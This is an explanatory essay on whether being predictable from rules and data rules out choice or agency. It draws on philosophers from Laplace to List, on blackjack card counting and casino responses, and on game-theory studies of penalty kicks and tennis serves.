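# Predictability and agency: what predicting behaviour from rules and data does and does not show

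## The argument and the terms it uses

Philosophers have long disputed whether people still decide how to behave if others can predict what they will do. The dispute began with human beings, whose actions a god might know in advance or the laws of nature might determine, and it now also covers animals, companies and computer programs.

Christian List, a philosopher in Munich, dislikes alcoholic drinks and orders something else every time he eats out. His friends know this, so they can predict his order before he opens the menu. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) holds that he still makes a real choice. He could order alcohol or not when he walks in, the decision is up to him, and his friends predict it correctly because they understand his reason for it. By contrast, List cites work on artificial intelligence by Krausová and Hazan (2013) and by Sanchis (2018) that ties free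 will to unpredictability.

Stated for any system whatever, the case against choice runs like this:

1. Anyone who has the system's rules and its inputs can compute its outputs before it produces them.
2. If someone can compute an output beforehand, the system does not choose that output.
3. So the system does not choose its outputs.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 1 is a factual claim that is true of a pocket calculator but doubtful for many other things. The more interesting reply doesn't dispute premise 1 but denies premise 2, on the grounds that even a very accurate forecast doesn't show whether the system chose what it did. List's drink example is meant as a counterexample to premise 2, since his friends can work out what he will order and he still chooses it.

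A defender of premise 2 could reasonably reply that the friends do not calculate what List will do from his rules and inputs. They reason from one fact about his taste, and they could be wrong (he might accept a glass of champagne at a wedding). Perhaps a complete and infallible calculation would exclude choice even though a friend's good guess does not, so the kind of prediction matters.

### What a prediction is

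A prediction is a statement of what a system will do, made in advance from information about its rules, inputs, aims or past behaviour. Predictions differ in who makes them, what information they are based on, how detailed they are, how early they are made, and how successful they are.

Who makes the prediction matters because predictors differ in what they can find out and what they can disturb. List's friends are sitting at the table with him, so they could announce their forecast, and he could order a beer to annoy them. They are embedded predictors, which means that they are part of the world they predict and can affect it, unlike an external observer who never interferes.

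In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrates the role of information with three urns, one holding only black balls and the other two only white. Somebody is about to draw from urn C. A person who does not know which urn holds the black balls should put the chance of drawing one at one third. If she learns that urn A holds white balls, the chance rises to one half, and if she learns the same about B, she is certain that the ball will be black. Her forecast has gone from a guess to a certainty without any change in urn C. It is hard to see, then, how a change in the friends' knowledge could take a choice away from List. A defender of premise 2 will say that the black balls were in C from the start, and that a standing fact of that kind is what excludes choice. This is a serious answer, but it concerns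 whatever fixes the outcome, which is a separate topic from prediction and is called determinism.

Predictions made further ahead are often less detailed. The astronomer Edmond Halley recognised the comet of 1682 as the one seen in 1531 and 1607, and he announced decades ahead that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Much later, Alexis Clairaut calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path and gave a narrower prediction, putting its closest approach to the sun near the beginning of April 1759. Laplace reports this as a success. Predictions about people are similar. A friend can say years in advance that List will not have wine, but only the waiter, half a minute in advance, can say that he will have tonic water with lime.

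The last setting, success, means little unless it is compared with the base rate, which is the success a predictor would have by always naming the most common outcome. If sixty of every hundred diners order wine, someone who predicts wine for everybody is right 60 per cent of the time without knowing anything about any of them, and a method that is right 65 per cent of the time improves on that by only five points. The base rate depends on which outcomes are counted. List's friends do very well compared with the base rate for diners in general, but "no alcohol" is right every time for List's own past orders, so the friends add nothing to that base rate unless they can name the drink.

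The prediction in Premise 1 is of the most extreme kind in nearly every respect, with complete rules, complete inputs, the exact output and no errors. List's friends succeed at a much more limited kind of prediction, and their success is poor evidence that anyone could achieve the kind in Premise 1.

### Determinism, agency and free will

Determinism is the thesis that a system's complete state and its laws fix every later state. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, Carl Hoefer defines it for the world as a whole as the thesis that, given the way things are at one time, natural law fixes the way things go thereafter. Neither definition mentions a predictor.

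Agency is the capacity to act toward goals based on how one represents the world, so that different reasons would lead to different actions. List has this capacity when he orders, because he would do something different if he came to like wine or heard that the kitchen had run out of everything else. Choosing, in the sense premise 2 requires, means exercising this capacity over a set of options.

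Free will is a stronger notion, the control over one's choices that many philosophers think responsibility requires. Timothy O'Connor and Christopher Franklin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), introduce it as "a significant kind of control over one's actions" and report that philosophers have disagreed for centuries about which kind. Some accounts centre on the freedom to do otherwise, and others on the power to determine oneself. List's own conditions for free will include having real alternatives.

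Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist in a deterministic world. Incompatibilism is the view that it cannot. Incompatibilists divide into libertarians, who accept free will and reject determinism, and sceptics, who think that we have no free will. In a survey of professional philosophers that List cites, almost 60 per cent of respondents described themselves as compatibilists. This does not show that compatibilism is true, but it does mean that nobody can treat the step from "deterministic" to "unfree" as obvious.

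The classical compatibilists, Thomas Hobbes among them, argued that the opposite of freedom is constraint. By their account, List could have ordered wine because he would have ordered it if he had preferred it. Their critics replied that this is not enough, because free will also requires that he could have preferred it. This dispute is about free will, but premise 2 is about choosing. Someone who thinks that determinism destroys free will can still grant that List picks his drink for a reason. An argument against free will therefore needs a further step to count as an argument against agency.

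### Four claims that come apart

A person who says that a system "only does what it was always going to do" may mean any of four things: that it is determined (the laws and its earlier state fix its behaviour), predictable in principle (some possible predictor could foresee its behaviour), predictable in practice (an actual predictor can foresee its behaviour with the information and time available), or controlled by somebody else. All four can hold at once, but none of the first three implies the fourth, and there are other cases where one can hold without another.

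Take a molecule of air. Laplace held that its path is just as regular as a planet's orbit and that the only difference lies in our ignorance. If he was right, the laws fix the path, his ideal intellect could foresee it, and no actual predictor comes anywhere near doing so. (Chaos and the cost of computation can defeat a forecast even where somebody knows the rules exactly.)

Determinism can also hold where prediction is impossible in principle, at least for a whole class of predictors. Hoefer describes a woman, Mary, who stays outdoors on a clear night because a bright blue star has caught her eye. A month earlier, the starlight that reached her was still outside the solar system. If we change the case so that the star flares up with no earlier sign, the state of a large enough region of space still fixes what Mary does. But no signal travels faster than light, so no predictor on Earth could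 have had the relevant information a month before, whatever its computing power. An intellect that surveyed all of space at once could have had it, so a claim that behaviour is "predictable in principle" needs to specify the predictor.

Prediction without determinism is easier to find. Physicists can predict that about half of the atoms in a radioactive sample will decay within its half-life. Out of a million atoms, 500,000 will be left after that time, give or take about 500. On the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, nothing in the earlier state of the world determines when any single atom will decay. Some rival interpretations are deterministic, but the forecast is equally good whichever interpretation is correct. Hoefer concludes that for human beings and other finite predictors, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all".

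Prediction and control can occur separately. An astronomer can predict an eclipse without having any control over it. If a puppeteer tosses a coin before each movement and lifts the marionette's left arm for heads and its right arm for tails, the marionette makes no movements of its own, yet nobody, including the puppeteer, can predict before the toss which arm will rise.

The marionette is also Hoefer's image for what people fear in determinism. A demon who knew the state of the world a hundred years before your birth could watch your life with a condescending smile, as one watches a puppet that knows nothing of its strings. But Hoefer points out that if physical necessity ties our every move to the far past, the worry remains whether or not anybody can do the calculation. This weakens premise 2, because prediction is no longer the source of the worry. It also leads to a better argument,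 which runs from a past we cannot change to actions we cannot avoid. Philosophers call this the consequence argument, and a reply about List's drink does not answer it.

How well a puppet's strings describe the causes of an action depends on how far back one traces those causes. Hoefer's example is Ted, who goes to the fridge for a beer because the game is on, he is a bit thirsty and he has enjoyed other Saturdays like this one. These causes look like Ted's reasons. Under determinism, the state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature together also entail that he gets the beer, but that state does not look like one of his reasons. No other person controls Ted in either case. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, whom O'Connor and Franklin quote, held that if another being determines my will, the act belongs to that being and not to me. This principle plainly covers a puppeteer, but the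 incompatibilist has to show that it also covers the laws of nature, which have no will.

### Laplace, Kant and Mill

Laplace gave premise 1 its strongest form. He imagined an intellect that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every being in it at one instant, and that could analyse all this data. Nothing would be uncertain to this intellect, which later writers called Laplace's demon, and it would know the future as well as the past. Laplace thought astronomy gave a faint idea of such an intellect, but that the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from it. His passage describes determinism in terms of what a predictor could know, which has made it easy to confuse determinism with predictability.

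Laplace meant it to cover the will. Even the freest will, he wrote, cannot produce an action without a motive, and if a will acted in one situation and stayed idle in another exactly like it, the choice would be an effect without a cause. This rules out choice without motives. Laplace does not argue that people who act from motives fail to choose, so readers have to supply premise 2 themselves.

Kant had already rejected that premise in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). He wrote that if we knew a man's every motive, even the smallest, and every outside circumstance that could act on them, we could calculate his future conduct "with as great certainty as a lunar or solar eclipse" and still maintain that he is free.

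Kant rejected ordinary compatibilism, though the sentence taken alone could pass for it. If a man is free only in the sense that his own ideas move him, and earlier events necessitate those ideas, then Kant thinks he has the freedom of a turnspit, a device that turns roasting meat by itself once someone has wound it up. Kant's solution is that the calculable man is the man as he appears in time. The same man as he is in himself is outside time, and there his character is his own work. A forecast covers only the appearances, so it leaves his freedom intact. O'Connor and Franklin therefore count Kant, with Spinoza and Reid, as a clear exception to the compatibilism that prevailed among early modern philosophers. His denial of premise 2 is available only to someone who believes in a self outside time, and he admits that the solution involves great difficulty. He accepted it because he thought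 the alternative was worse. If time belonged to things in themselves, he argued, a human being would be a marionette or an automaton that God had built and wound up.

John Stuart Mill wanted the same result without the timeless self. In *A System of Logic* (1843), he argued that if we knew a person thoroughly, and knew all the inducements acting on him, we could predict his conduct as surely as any physical event. Any doubt we have comes from doubt about whether we really know him. People do not feel less free because those close to them are sure what they will do, and they sometimes resent being doubted, for example when a friend wonders aloud whether they will repay a loan. "We may be free, and yet another may have reason to be perfectly certain" how we will use our freedom. Mill adds that the religious defenders of free will had always held it consistent with God's foreknowledge, and that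 if it is consistent with God's, it is consistent with anyone's.

These points are weaker than they look. The first is about how free we feel, which might mislead us, and the second has force only for those who agree with the theologians. Mill's main argument rests on his view that causation is only invariable and unconditional sequence. He thinks we also imagine a "mysterious constraint" that a cause exerts on its effect, and then recoil from the idea that motives constrain us in that way. He blames this on the word "necessity". People call death from lack of food necessary because nothing will prevent it if the food does not come. They don't call death from poison necessary, although it is just as much caused, because an antidote may prevent it. Mill thinks philosophers who call human actions necessary wrongly treat them like death from starvation. He compares actions to death from poison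 because, except in some cases of mania, another motive can always counteract the one at work.

For Mill, fatalism is the mistake of forgetting this. The fatalist believes that an outcome will happen whatever we do to prevent it, and he often believes this about his own character. Mill answers that a man's wish to change his character is one of the causes that shape it. He considers the objection, from a follower of the social reformer Robert Owen, that the wish also comes from circumstances the man did not choose. Mill replies "Most true" and concedes that the Owenite's position is unassailable if he stops there, but he rejects the further claim that the man is powerless. Mill thinks that believing we cannot change our character is very different from believing we will not change it unless we want to, and that only someone who already wants to change can find the first belief depressing.

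## Card counting: predicting from fixed rules and a partial record

Premise 1 supposes a predictor with complete rules and complete inputs. A card counter in blackjack knows all the rules but has seen only some of the cards, and mathematicians have worked out how much she can predict from those. Other people can also predict what the counter and the dealer will do. The game therefore lets us compare the cards, the dealer and the counter, which are all partly predictable but differ greatly in how much, if anything, they choose.

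### The game and its odds

In blackjack, or twenty-one, each player plays only against the dealer, who works for the casino. The aim is to hold a higher total than the dealer without going over 21. Jacks, queens and kings count ten, so a deck of 52 has sixteen "tens", and an ace counts one or eleven. The player bets, gets two cards and sees one of the dealer's. She can then draw more cards or stand. With some hands she can also double her bet and take exactly one more card, or split a pair into two hands with a bet on each. If she goes over 21 she loses at once, even if the dealer later goes over too. An ace and a ten on the first two cards make a "blackjack", which normally pays her one and a half times her bet.

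The dealer plays last, drawing on 16 or less and standing on 17 or more. Van der Genugten (1995) writes in *Blackjack in Holland Casino's* that the dealer has "no choice at all". If the only player left is standing on 18 and the dealer has 17, the dealer has to stand and lose.

In blackjack, used cards stay out of the deck until the next shuffle, so every hand changes the odds for later hands, whereas each spin in roulette is independent. A two-card 21 needs an ace and a ten-value card, in either order. A full deck has 4 aces and 16 ten-value cards, so the chance of being dealt a two-card 21 is 2 × 4 × 16 / (52 × 51), or 4.8 per cent. If ten low cards have gone and all the aces and ten-value cards remain, the chance rises to 2 × 4 × 16 / (42 × 41), or 7.4 per cent. The dealer's chance rises equally, but the player loses only her bet when he has a two-card 21 and wins one and a half times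 her bet when she has one, so the change favours her.

### Thorp's calculation

Because the dealer's rule is fixed, a player can calculate the best strategy against it. Roger Baldwin and three fellow soldiers spent eight months doing so on Army desk calculators, according to GGB News' *Blackjack Groundbreaker Baldwin Dies*, and published their strategy in 1956. In Ford's (2009) summary of its main part, a player without an ace that counts as eleven stands on 13 or more if the dealer shows a two or three, on 12 or more if the dealer shows a four, five or six, and otherwise only on 17 or more. This is much better than copying the dealer, which loses the player about 5.7 per cent of the amount bet, according to Ethier and Lee's *Snackjack* (2019). The player loses this much because he goes bust first, so the dealer wins whenever both would have gone over.

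Baldwin's group still expected their player to lose 0.62 per cent, and their table treated every hand as coming from a full deck. Edward Thorp, a mathematician, copied the strategy onto a palm-sized card and tried it in Las Vegas in 1958. He then realised that the advantage must shift between casino and player as the cards ran out, according to UCI Libraries' *Finding the Edge* (2019).

Edward Thorp, in *A Favorable Strategy for Twenty-One* (1961), worked out by how much. A deck has about 34 million subsets that differ for the purposes of blackjack, far too many to solve one by one. Thorp picked a few and had an IBM 704 computer find the best play for each, along with the player's expectation, meaning her average profit per unit bet. Some of his results:

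| Cards in the deck | Player's expectation |
|---|---|
| Full deck | −0.21% |
| No aces | −2.72% |
| No fours | +2.36% |
| No fives | +3.29% |
| No eights | +0.05% |
| 12 tens instead of 16 | −2.15% |
| 24 tens instead of 16 | +3.94% |

(Ethier and Lee give +0.04 per cent for the full deck, under rules that were once standard on the Las Vegas Strip.)

Fives matter so much because the rules require the dealer to draw on every total from 12 to 16, and a five is the only card that brings all of those totals to between 17 and 21. Without fives, he goes bust more often. The player suffers less because she can stand on 12.

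Thorp found that the effect of tens depends almost entirely on their proportion in the deck rather than their number. Adding eight tens to a full deck gives 24 tens in 60 cards, or 40 per cent. A single deck never holds 24 tens, but the proportion is the same in real play when twelve other cards have gone and no tens have.

The simplest winning method is to bet low until all four fives have appeared and then bet high. Thorp estimated that this happens in about 3.5 to 10 per cent of deals, depending on the number of players. Take 5 per cent, and suppose the counter bets ten units when the fives are gone and one unit otherwise. Over 100 deals she can expect:

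- 5 deals × 10 units × 3.29% = a gain of 1.645 units
- 95 deals × 1 unit × 0.21% = a loss of 0.1995 units

That leaves her about 1.45 units ahead on 145 units bet, or 1 per cent. Thorp noted that the method makes a profit even if the large bet is only three times the small one, and that casinos generally allowed the large bet to be 100 to 500 times the small one. He also outlined a better method based on tens, which gives the player an advantage almost half the time.

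### An average, never the next card

With an edge of 3.29 per cent, the counter can predict very little about the hand in front of her. Time's *Beating the Dealer* (1963) expressed this edge as odds of roughly 52 to 48. If she predicted a win whenever the fives were gone, she would be wrong nearly half the time.

Her forecast is about the long run. If we treat each of these hands as a one-unit bet at even money, she should be about 3 units ahead after 100 hands, but luck will typically move the result by 10 units either way. After 10,000 hands she should be 329 units ahead, and luck will typically move the result by only 100. If the fives are gone in one deal out of twenty, she needs 200,000 deals to get 10,000 such hands. Van der Genugten estimates that a professional who works 2,000 hours a year gets through about 100,000 deals, so this would take about two years.

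A simpler game shows how a record of past cards helps a predictor. Thorp and Walden (1973), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Card Counting with Applications to Trente-et-Quarante and Baccarat*, imagine a casino that offers even money on the next card being red. Two people sit through 26 cards from a single deck, 16 black and 10 red. One has paid no attention, so for her the bet is still fair. The other knows that 16 of the 26 remaining cards are red, so for her the bet has an average profit of 6/26 of the stake, or 23 per cent. The shuffle has already settled the next card's colour, and as with Laplace's urns, the two differ only in what they know. The attentive player still can't say what the card is unless it is the last one in the deck, and blackjack dealers reshuffle well before that.

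Thorp and Walden proved, roughly, that the player's expectation spreads out as the pack shrinks, so very good and very bad situations both become more common. They added that her average expectation does not fall as the cards run out and may rise. In *On the fundamental theorem of card counting*, Ethier and Levin (2004) gave a simpler proof and clarified that if the player never changes her strategy, her average expectation stays the same and only the spread grows. A counter therefore gains nothing from counting unless she varies her bets or her play.

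This also means that the sum above was slightly generous. If the average over all deals stays at about −0.21 per cent, and 5 per cent of deals are much better than that, the others must be somewhat worse. Allowing for this brings the profit down from 1.45 units to about 1.3. (The exact figure lies between the two, because part of the 3.29 per cent comes from playing differently once the fives have gone.)

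### The deck, the dealer and the counter

Individual cards are the hardest thing at the table to predict. The best guess for the first card's value is ten, which is right 31 per cent of the time. The dealer's play is the easiest to predict, since anyone who knows the rules and can see his cards knows whether he will draw. The counter's play is nearly as easy, at least for someone who has her strategy table and has kept the same count.

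The deck has no agency, so being hard to predict is not enough to make something able to choose. This doesn't yet address premise 2, which leaves open what to say about outputs that nobody can compute.

The card counter is a more serious problem for it. She has 16, the dealer shows a ten, and she draws, as anyone could have predicted by looking up the hand in a strategy table. But she follows the table because she wants to win and has good reason to think it is the best way to do so, and she would play differently if that reason changed. Pacific Standard's *On Vegas Strip, Blackjack Rule Change Is Sleight of Hand* reports that two casinos cut the payout on a blackjack from three-to-two to six-to-five. A player gets a blackjack that the dealer doesn't match in about 4.65 per cent of hands, and each would now pay 0.3 units less per unit bet, which costs her 1.4 per cent of everything she bets.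 This is more than the counter's whole profit in the calculation above, so if she is trying to win money, she will work this out and leave.

The dealer also draws on 16. An observer can predict the dealer's draw and the player's with equal confidence, each from a written rule, yet the dealer isn't trying to win the hand. We can see the difference if the dealer shows a six instead of a ten. The player will then stand on her 16, while the dealer would still draw on his, whatever she held.

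Even this doesn't separate the counter from a machine. Thorp remarked that with minor changes his program could play blackjack directly and almost perfectly. Two engineers later built a blackjack machine called Mark II and took it to Las Vegas. Banning recounts that it won $29 in its first ten minutes at the Flamingo. A machine using the same table as the counter would make the same moves in the same situations. A dealer can also be a machine. Parlett Games describes the play of slot machines and online casinos as "equally predictable" to the human dealer's.

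So someone could predict every move correctly whether the player was a person trying to win, an employee following instructions or a device with no stake in the game. Telling them apart takes other evidence, such as what each would do if the payouts changed or someone offered a bribe. Even that evidence might not be enough to classify a program that could work out a new strategy for new rules.

The dealer may have more agency than this suggests. He took the job, presumably wants to keep it, and could walk away in the middle of a deal. On this view, he exercises agency by taking the job and following the rule, and the prediction that he will draw on 16 assumes that he will keep following it. That assumption sometimes failed. UCI Libraries quote Thorp's account of dealers who peeked at the top card and, if it was good for the player, dealt her the one underneath. Because a dealer can cheat,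 dealing honestly is also his decision. He has agency by the definition given earlier, because different reasons would lead him to act differently.

As long as the dealer keeps the casino's rule, whether he draws on 16 is not up to him, and everyone can predict what he will do. A defender of premise 2 can accept all this and still point to the dealer's draw, which is the best case for the premise that blackjack offers. But the rule both removes the dealer's discretion and makes his draw predictable, and the prediction plays no part in removing his discretion.

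The older form of the game supports this reading. The law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson (2023), writing on behalf of California cardrooms that wanted to show that modern blackjack is a different game, cites nineteenth-century rulebooks in which the dealer could stand, draw or split as he saw fit. A dealer like that had more to decide and was harder to predict, and both were true because the rules left him free. (Thorp noted that a dealer at home still has this freedom, and that playing against him calls for game theory.)

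The counter is about as predictable as the dealer, even though she has all the options that he lacks. No house rule stops her from standing on 16 against a ten, for example, so her predictability doesn't show that she lacks discretion.

### How the casinos answered

Thorp's forecasts depended on rules that the casinos could change. His 1962 book *Beat the Dealer* made the method public, and early in 1964, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Counting a legend*, casino owners and operators met to discuss how to respond. On 1 April the Nevada Resort Hotel Association announced that casinos would restrict splitting and doubling and would reshuffle after only a couple of deals. The LA Times reported the changes the next day under the headline "Vegas Casinos Cry Uncle, Change Rules".

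The restrictions raised the house's advantage against all players, including the great majority who couldn't count. UCI Libraries report that people stopped playing and the casinos had to bring back the old rules. By 15 June the National Observer had run the headline "Gamblers Shuffle Blackjack Rules Back to Old Deal".

Reshuffling works against card counting because it makes the record of dealt cards useless. When a dealer at the Flamingo reshuffled in the middle of Mark II's game, the machine lost its advantage. *Time* had already noted in 1963 that shuffling after every hand slows the game and costs the casino money.

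Dealing from several decks at once is cheaper, and the Thorp–Walden theorem explains why it helps. In a game like the red-card bet, Ethier and Levin's formula puts the typical size of the player's advantage or disadvantage after 26 cards at 14 per cent with one deck and 1.7 per cent with six. With more decks, good situations come later and give the player a smaller advantage, although Thorp was right that the arithmetic is not much harder, since a counter only has to divide her count by the number of decks left. Van der Genugten found that casinos in the Netherlands let dealers reshuffle after half the cards instead of two thirds, and that dealers did so only when professional counters joined the game.

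Casinos also used prediction to catch counters. A counter bets more when the remaining cards favour her, so staff who keep the same count can predict when she will raise her bet and recognise her by that pattern. More than forty years after Thorp's book appeared, a surveillance manager told the Review-Journal that it still shaped how casinos watch blackjack. Casinos barred Thorp, but he returned without his beard, in a sports jacket and tie, to places that had turned him away the day before.

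A prediction from fixed rules therefore holds only as long as someone keeps the rules fixed. Thorp could predict what a dealer would do with a hand of 16 in any casino in Nevada, but he couldn't use his tables to predict what the owners would do once the tables were published. He correctly predicted that players would hate the new rules of 1964, but he had to base that on what the players wanted, because there was no drawing rule to work it out from.

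## Game theory: predicting players from their aims

A casino blackjack dealer follows a fixed rule, but a dealer in a home game can stand on 14 in one hand and draw on 17 in the next, perhaps because he has noticed how his guests are playing. Thorp proposed finding the guest's best strategy against each fixed rule the home dealer could follow, then applying game theory to a dealer who mixes those rules. The first step repeats the casino calculation for each rule. The second is harder because the dealer is free to choose how often he follows each one. To predict that, a guest has to start from the dealer's aim, which is presumably to win his guests' money.

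Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A game theorist lists the players, the moves each can make, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of moves. She then assumes that the players know all this and prefer higher payoffs, and works out what they will do.

### Dominated moves and equilibrium

Two petrol stations face each other across a road. Every Monday each owner sets a high or a low price for the week without knowing what the other will do. The table gives their weekly profits in thousands of euros, with station A's profit first.

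| | B charges high | B charges low |
|---|---|---|
| A charges high | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A charges low | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more with the low price whatever B does. It earns 4 instead of 3 if B's price is high, and 1 instead of 0 if B's price is low. Game theorists say that the low price dominates the high one. The same holds for B, so we can predict that both will charge the low price without having watched either owner. If the town fined a station 2 for every week at the low price, the high price would dominate, and we would predict that both would charge it instead.

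In many games no move is dominated, so the forecast rests on equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by being the only one to change. Two low prices are also an equilibrium, although both owners would earn three times as much if they both charged the high price. The argument for expecting an equilibrium is that at any other combination of strategies, at least one player has a reason to switch. This is weaker than the argument from dominance, because A should charge the low price whatever she expects B to do, while in most other games a player has to be right about what the other will do.

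### A penalty kick

In football, a penalty takes about 0.3 seconds to reach the goal, as Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, points out. A goalkeeper who waits to see where the ball is going will get there too late, so he and the kicker have to choose a side at the same moment. Suppose these are the chances of a goal, with left and right as the kicker sees them:

| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
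|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots left | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Kicker shoots right | 0.8 | 0.6 |

No pair of definite moves is an equilibrium in a penalty kick. If the kicker is sure to shoot right, the keeper will dive right. The kicker would then rather shoot left, and the keeper would rather dive left, so one of them always has a reason to switch. In equilibrium, each player uses a mixed strategy, which gives each move a probability.

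Let *q* be the probability that the keeper dives left. The kicker's chances of scoring are then:

- shooting left: 0.5*q* + 0.9(1 − *q*) = 0.9 − 0.4*q*
- shooting right: 0.8*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*) = 0.6 + 0.2*q*

If one of these were larger, the kicker would always choose that side, and the keeper would have a reason to change. Both equal 0.7 when *q* is one half.

The same reasoning gives the kicker's strategy. If he shoots left with probability *p*, the chance of a goal is:

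- keeper dives left: 0.5*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*) = 0.8 − 0.3*p*
- keeper dives right: 0.9*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) = 0.6 + 0.3*p*

These are equal when *p* is one third, and both are again 0.7. So the forecast is that the kicker goes left one time in three, the keeper dives left half the time, and seven kicks in ten score. Like the card counter's edge, this forecast is about averages, so nobody can use it to predict where the next ball will go.

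A keeper can still guess fairly well. If he always expects a shot to the right, he is correct two times in three. But he concedes 0.9 of the kicks he guesses wrongly and 0.6 of those he guesses correctly, so overall he concedes 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.7, which gains him nothing because he would concede 0.7 anyway. A kicker who notices the habit can also shoot left every time and score with 0.9 of his kicks.

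A player can be hard to predict and still be exploitable. Suppose a kicker tries to be unpredictable by tossing a fair coin to choose his side. Nobody can guess his side more than half the time, which is the lowest rate possible with two options. Yet if the keeper always dives left, the kicker's chance of scoring is 1/2 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 0.8, or 0.65. He scores five fewer goals per hundred kicks than the kicker whose side a keeper can guess two times in three.

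Predictions from the payoffs can also be right where predictions from past kicks would be wrong. Suppose the kicker practises his left-hand shot until his chance of scoring with it when the keeper has gone the other way rises from 0.9 to 1.0. The keeper will now guard the left more, diving there four times in seven, and in the new equilibrium the kicker shoots left only two times in seven. This is less often than before he practised, even though that shot has improved. His overall chance of scoring still rises, from 0.70 to about 0.71.

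### Tennis serves and real penalties

If players mix their moves as the theory requires, all the moves a player uses should succeed equally often, since otherwise he would do better to use the more successful ones more often. The order of his moves should also be random, because an opponent could exploit any pattern.

Walker and Wooders, in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), looked for both in tennis. They used videotapes of ten matches between top players, eight of them tournament finals, to record which side each first serve went to and who won the point. The tapes do not show which side the receiver was expecting, so Walker and Wooders could not calculate the right mixture. They divided the serves by server and by side of the court, which gave 40 groups containing 3,026 serves to the left or right in total. Servers won 64 per cent of the points when they served to the receiver's left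 and 65 per cent when they served to his right. The two rates differed significantly, at the 5 per cent level, in only one group, and chance alone would produce about two.

The order of the serves fitted the theory less well. Even these players changed sides too often for a random sequence, as psychologists find that people also do when they try to produce random sequences. The test of win rates was also not very sensitive. In a typical example that Walker and Wooders constructed, the receiver should lean left two times in three. They calculated that if all receivers had leaned left only half the time, their combined test would have had a 0.58 probability of detecting the difference.

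*Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) removed most of that doubt with ball-tracking data on nearly 500,000 serves from over 3,000 matches. The men's win rates still showed no significant difference between the two sides. The women's fitted less well because of matches in which the receiver was in the lower half of the rankings. The test depends on the receiver's behaviour, because a receiver who favours one side too much makes serves to the other side more likely to win. Gauriot and colleagues suggest that men have more reason to get this balance right because the serve matters more in their game. Aces, which the receiver cannot touch, make up 8.7 per cent of men's first serves and 4.4 per cent of women's. Both men and women served in sequences that were not quite random.

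For penalties it is possible to go further, because everyone can see which way the keeper dives. Palacios-Huerta collected 1,417 of them from television programmes, mostly from the Italian, Spanish and English leagues between 1995 and 2000. He sorted them by the kicker's stronger side, which for a right-footed player is the keeper's right. These were the scoring rates:

| | Keeper dives to the weaker side | Keeper dives to the stronger side |
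|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots to his weaker side | 58.3% | 95.0% |
| Kicker shoots to his stronger side | 92.9% | 69.9% |

With these four numbers, the equations above imply that kickers should choose their weaker side 38.5 per cent of the time and keepers should dive there 42.0 per cent of the time. The kickers in the sample did so 40.0 per cent of the time and the keepers 42.3 per cent. These predictions are very close for a method that uses only the scoring rates and no information about the players' habits.

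The keepers went the same way as the ball in about half the kicks. Always diving to the kicker's stronger side would have raised that to 60 per cent, but they would still have conceded about 80 per cent of the kicks.

Palacios-Huerta also tested the 22 kickers and 20 keepers who were each involved in at least 30 penalties. Three of the 42 had significantly different success rates on the two sides of the goal, and chance alone would produce about two. He found no pattern in the order of their choices. Gauriot and colleagues object that he treats all of a player's penalties as one game, although a kicker usually faces a different keeper each time and the right mixture of sides depends on both players.

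Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002), in *Testing Mixed-Strategy Equilibria When Players Are Heterogeneous*, had already addressed this difficulty. They studied 459 penalties from the French and Italian leagues, and most of the kickers had taken only a few. So they worked out which predictions remain valid when players with different abilities are pooled. One is that kickers will shoot down the middle more often than keepers will stay there, and they did. In Palacios-Huerta's data, too, 7.5 per cent of kicks went to the centre, while keepers stayed there for only 1.7 per cent. Sentana (2025), in *Testing mixed strategies in the field*, avoided the problem by having junior players face the same opponents repeatedly, and his results were also consistent with the theory.

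*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) poses a more serious challenge to the tennis findings. It includes serves aimed at the receiver's body, takes account of the score and of where the last two serves went, and considers the server's chance of winning the whole game instead of the single point. Tennis scoring magnifies small advantages, so a server who raises his chance of winning each point from 50 to 55 per cent wins 62.3 per cent of his service games instead of 50. On this analysis, most of the top players in the study were not in equilibrium. Rafael Nadal won 71 per cent of his service games against Novak Djokovic, but could have won 91.5 per cent by choosing his serve directions better.

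That figure assumes that Djokovic would keep receiving the same way. Anderson and colleagues advise players against the strategy behind it, because it fixes the direction of every serve and a receiver would eventually learn it. The figure is therefore what a server could gain before his opponent adapted. The researchers attribute the missed opportunities mainly to servers' mistaken beliefs about where they and their opponents are strong. If this is right, the overall frequencies in professional sport are close to equilibrium, but a careful observer can still find opportunities in the record that the players have overlooked.

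### Where people depart from equilibrium

The forecasts are less accurate outside sport. Walker and Wooders ran their tests on a 1987 experiment by Barry O'Neill, in which 25 pairs of people played a card game 105 times for a nickel a round. Each player secretly chose an ace, a two, a three or a joker. In equilibrium, each player chooses the joker 40 per cent of the time and each of the other cards 20 per cent. For ten of the 50 players, the joker and the other cards won at significantly different rates, while chance alone would produce two or three such players. Fifteen players chose cards in sequences that were not random, and thirteen of those switched cards more often than random play would.

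One explanation is that unpredictability takes practice and these people had none. Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij tested this by bringing professional footballers into the laboratory. They reported that the professionals played close to equilibrium in card games as well. However, Gauriot and colleagues note that a later team could not replicate the result, and that Wooders has argued that even the original data do not fit equilibrium. So the skill may not transfer well from penalty kicks to other games.

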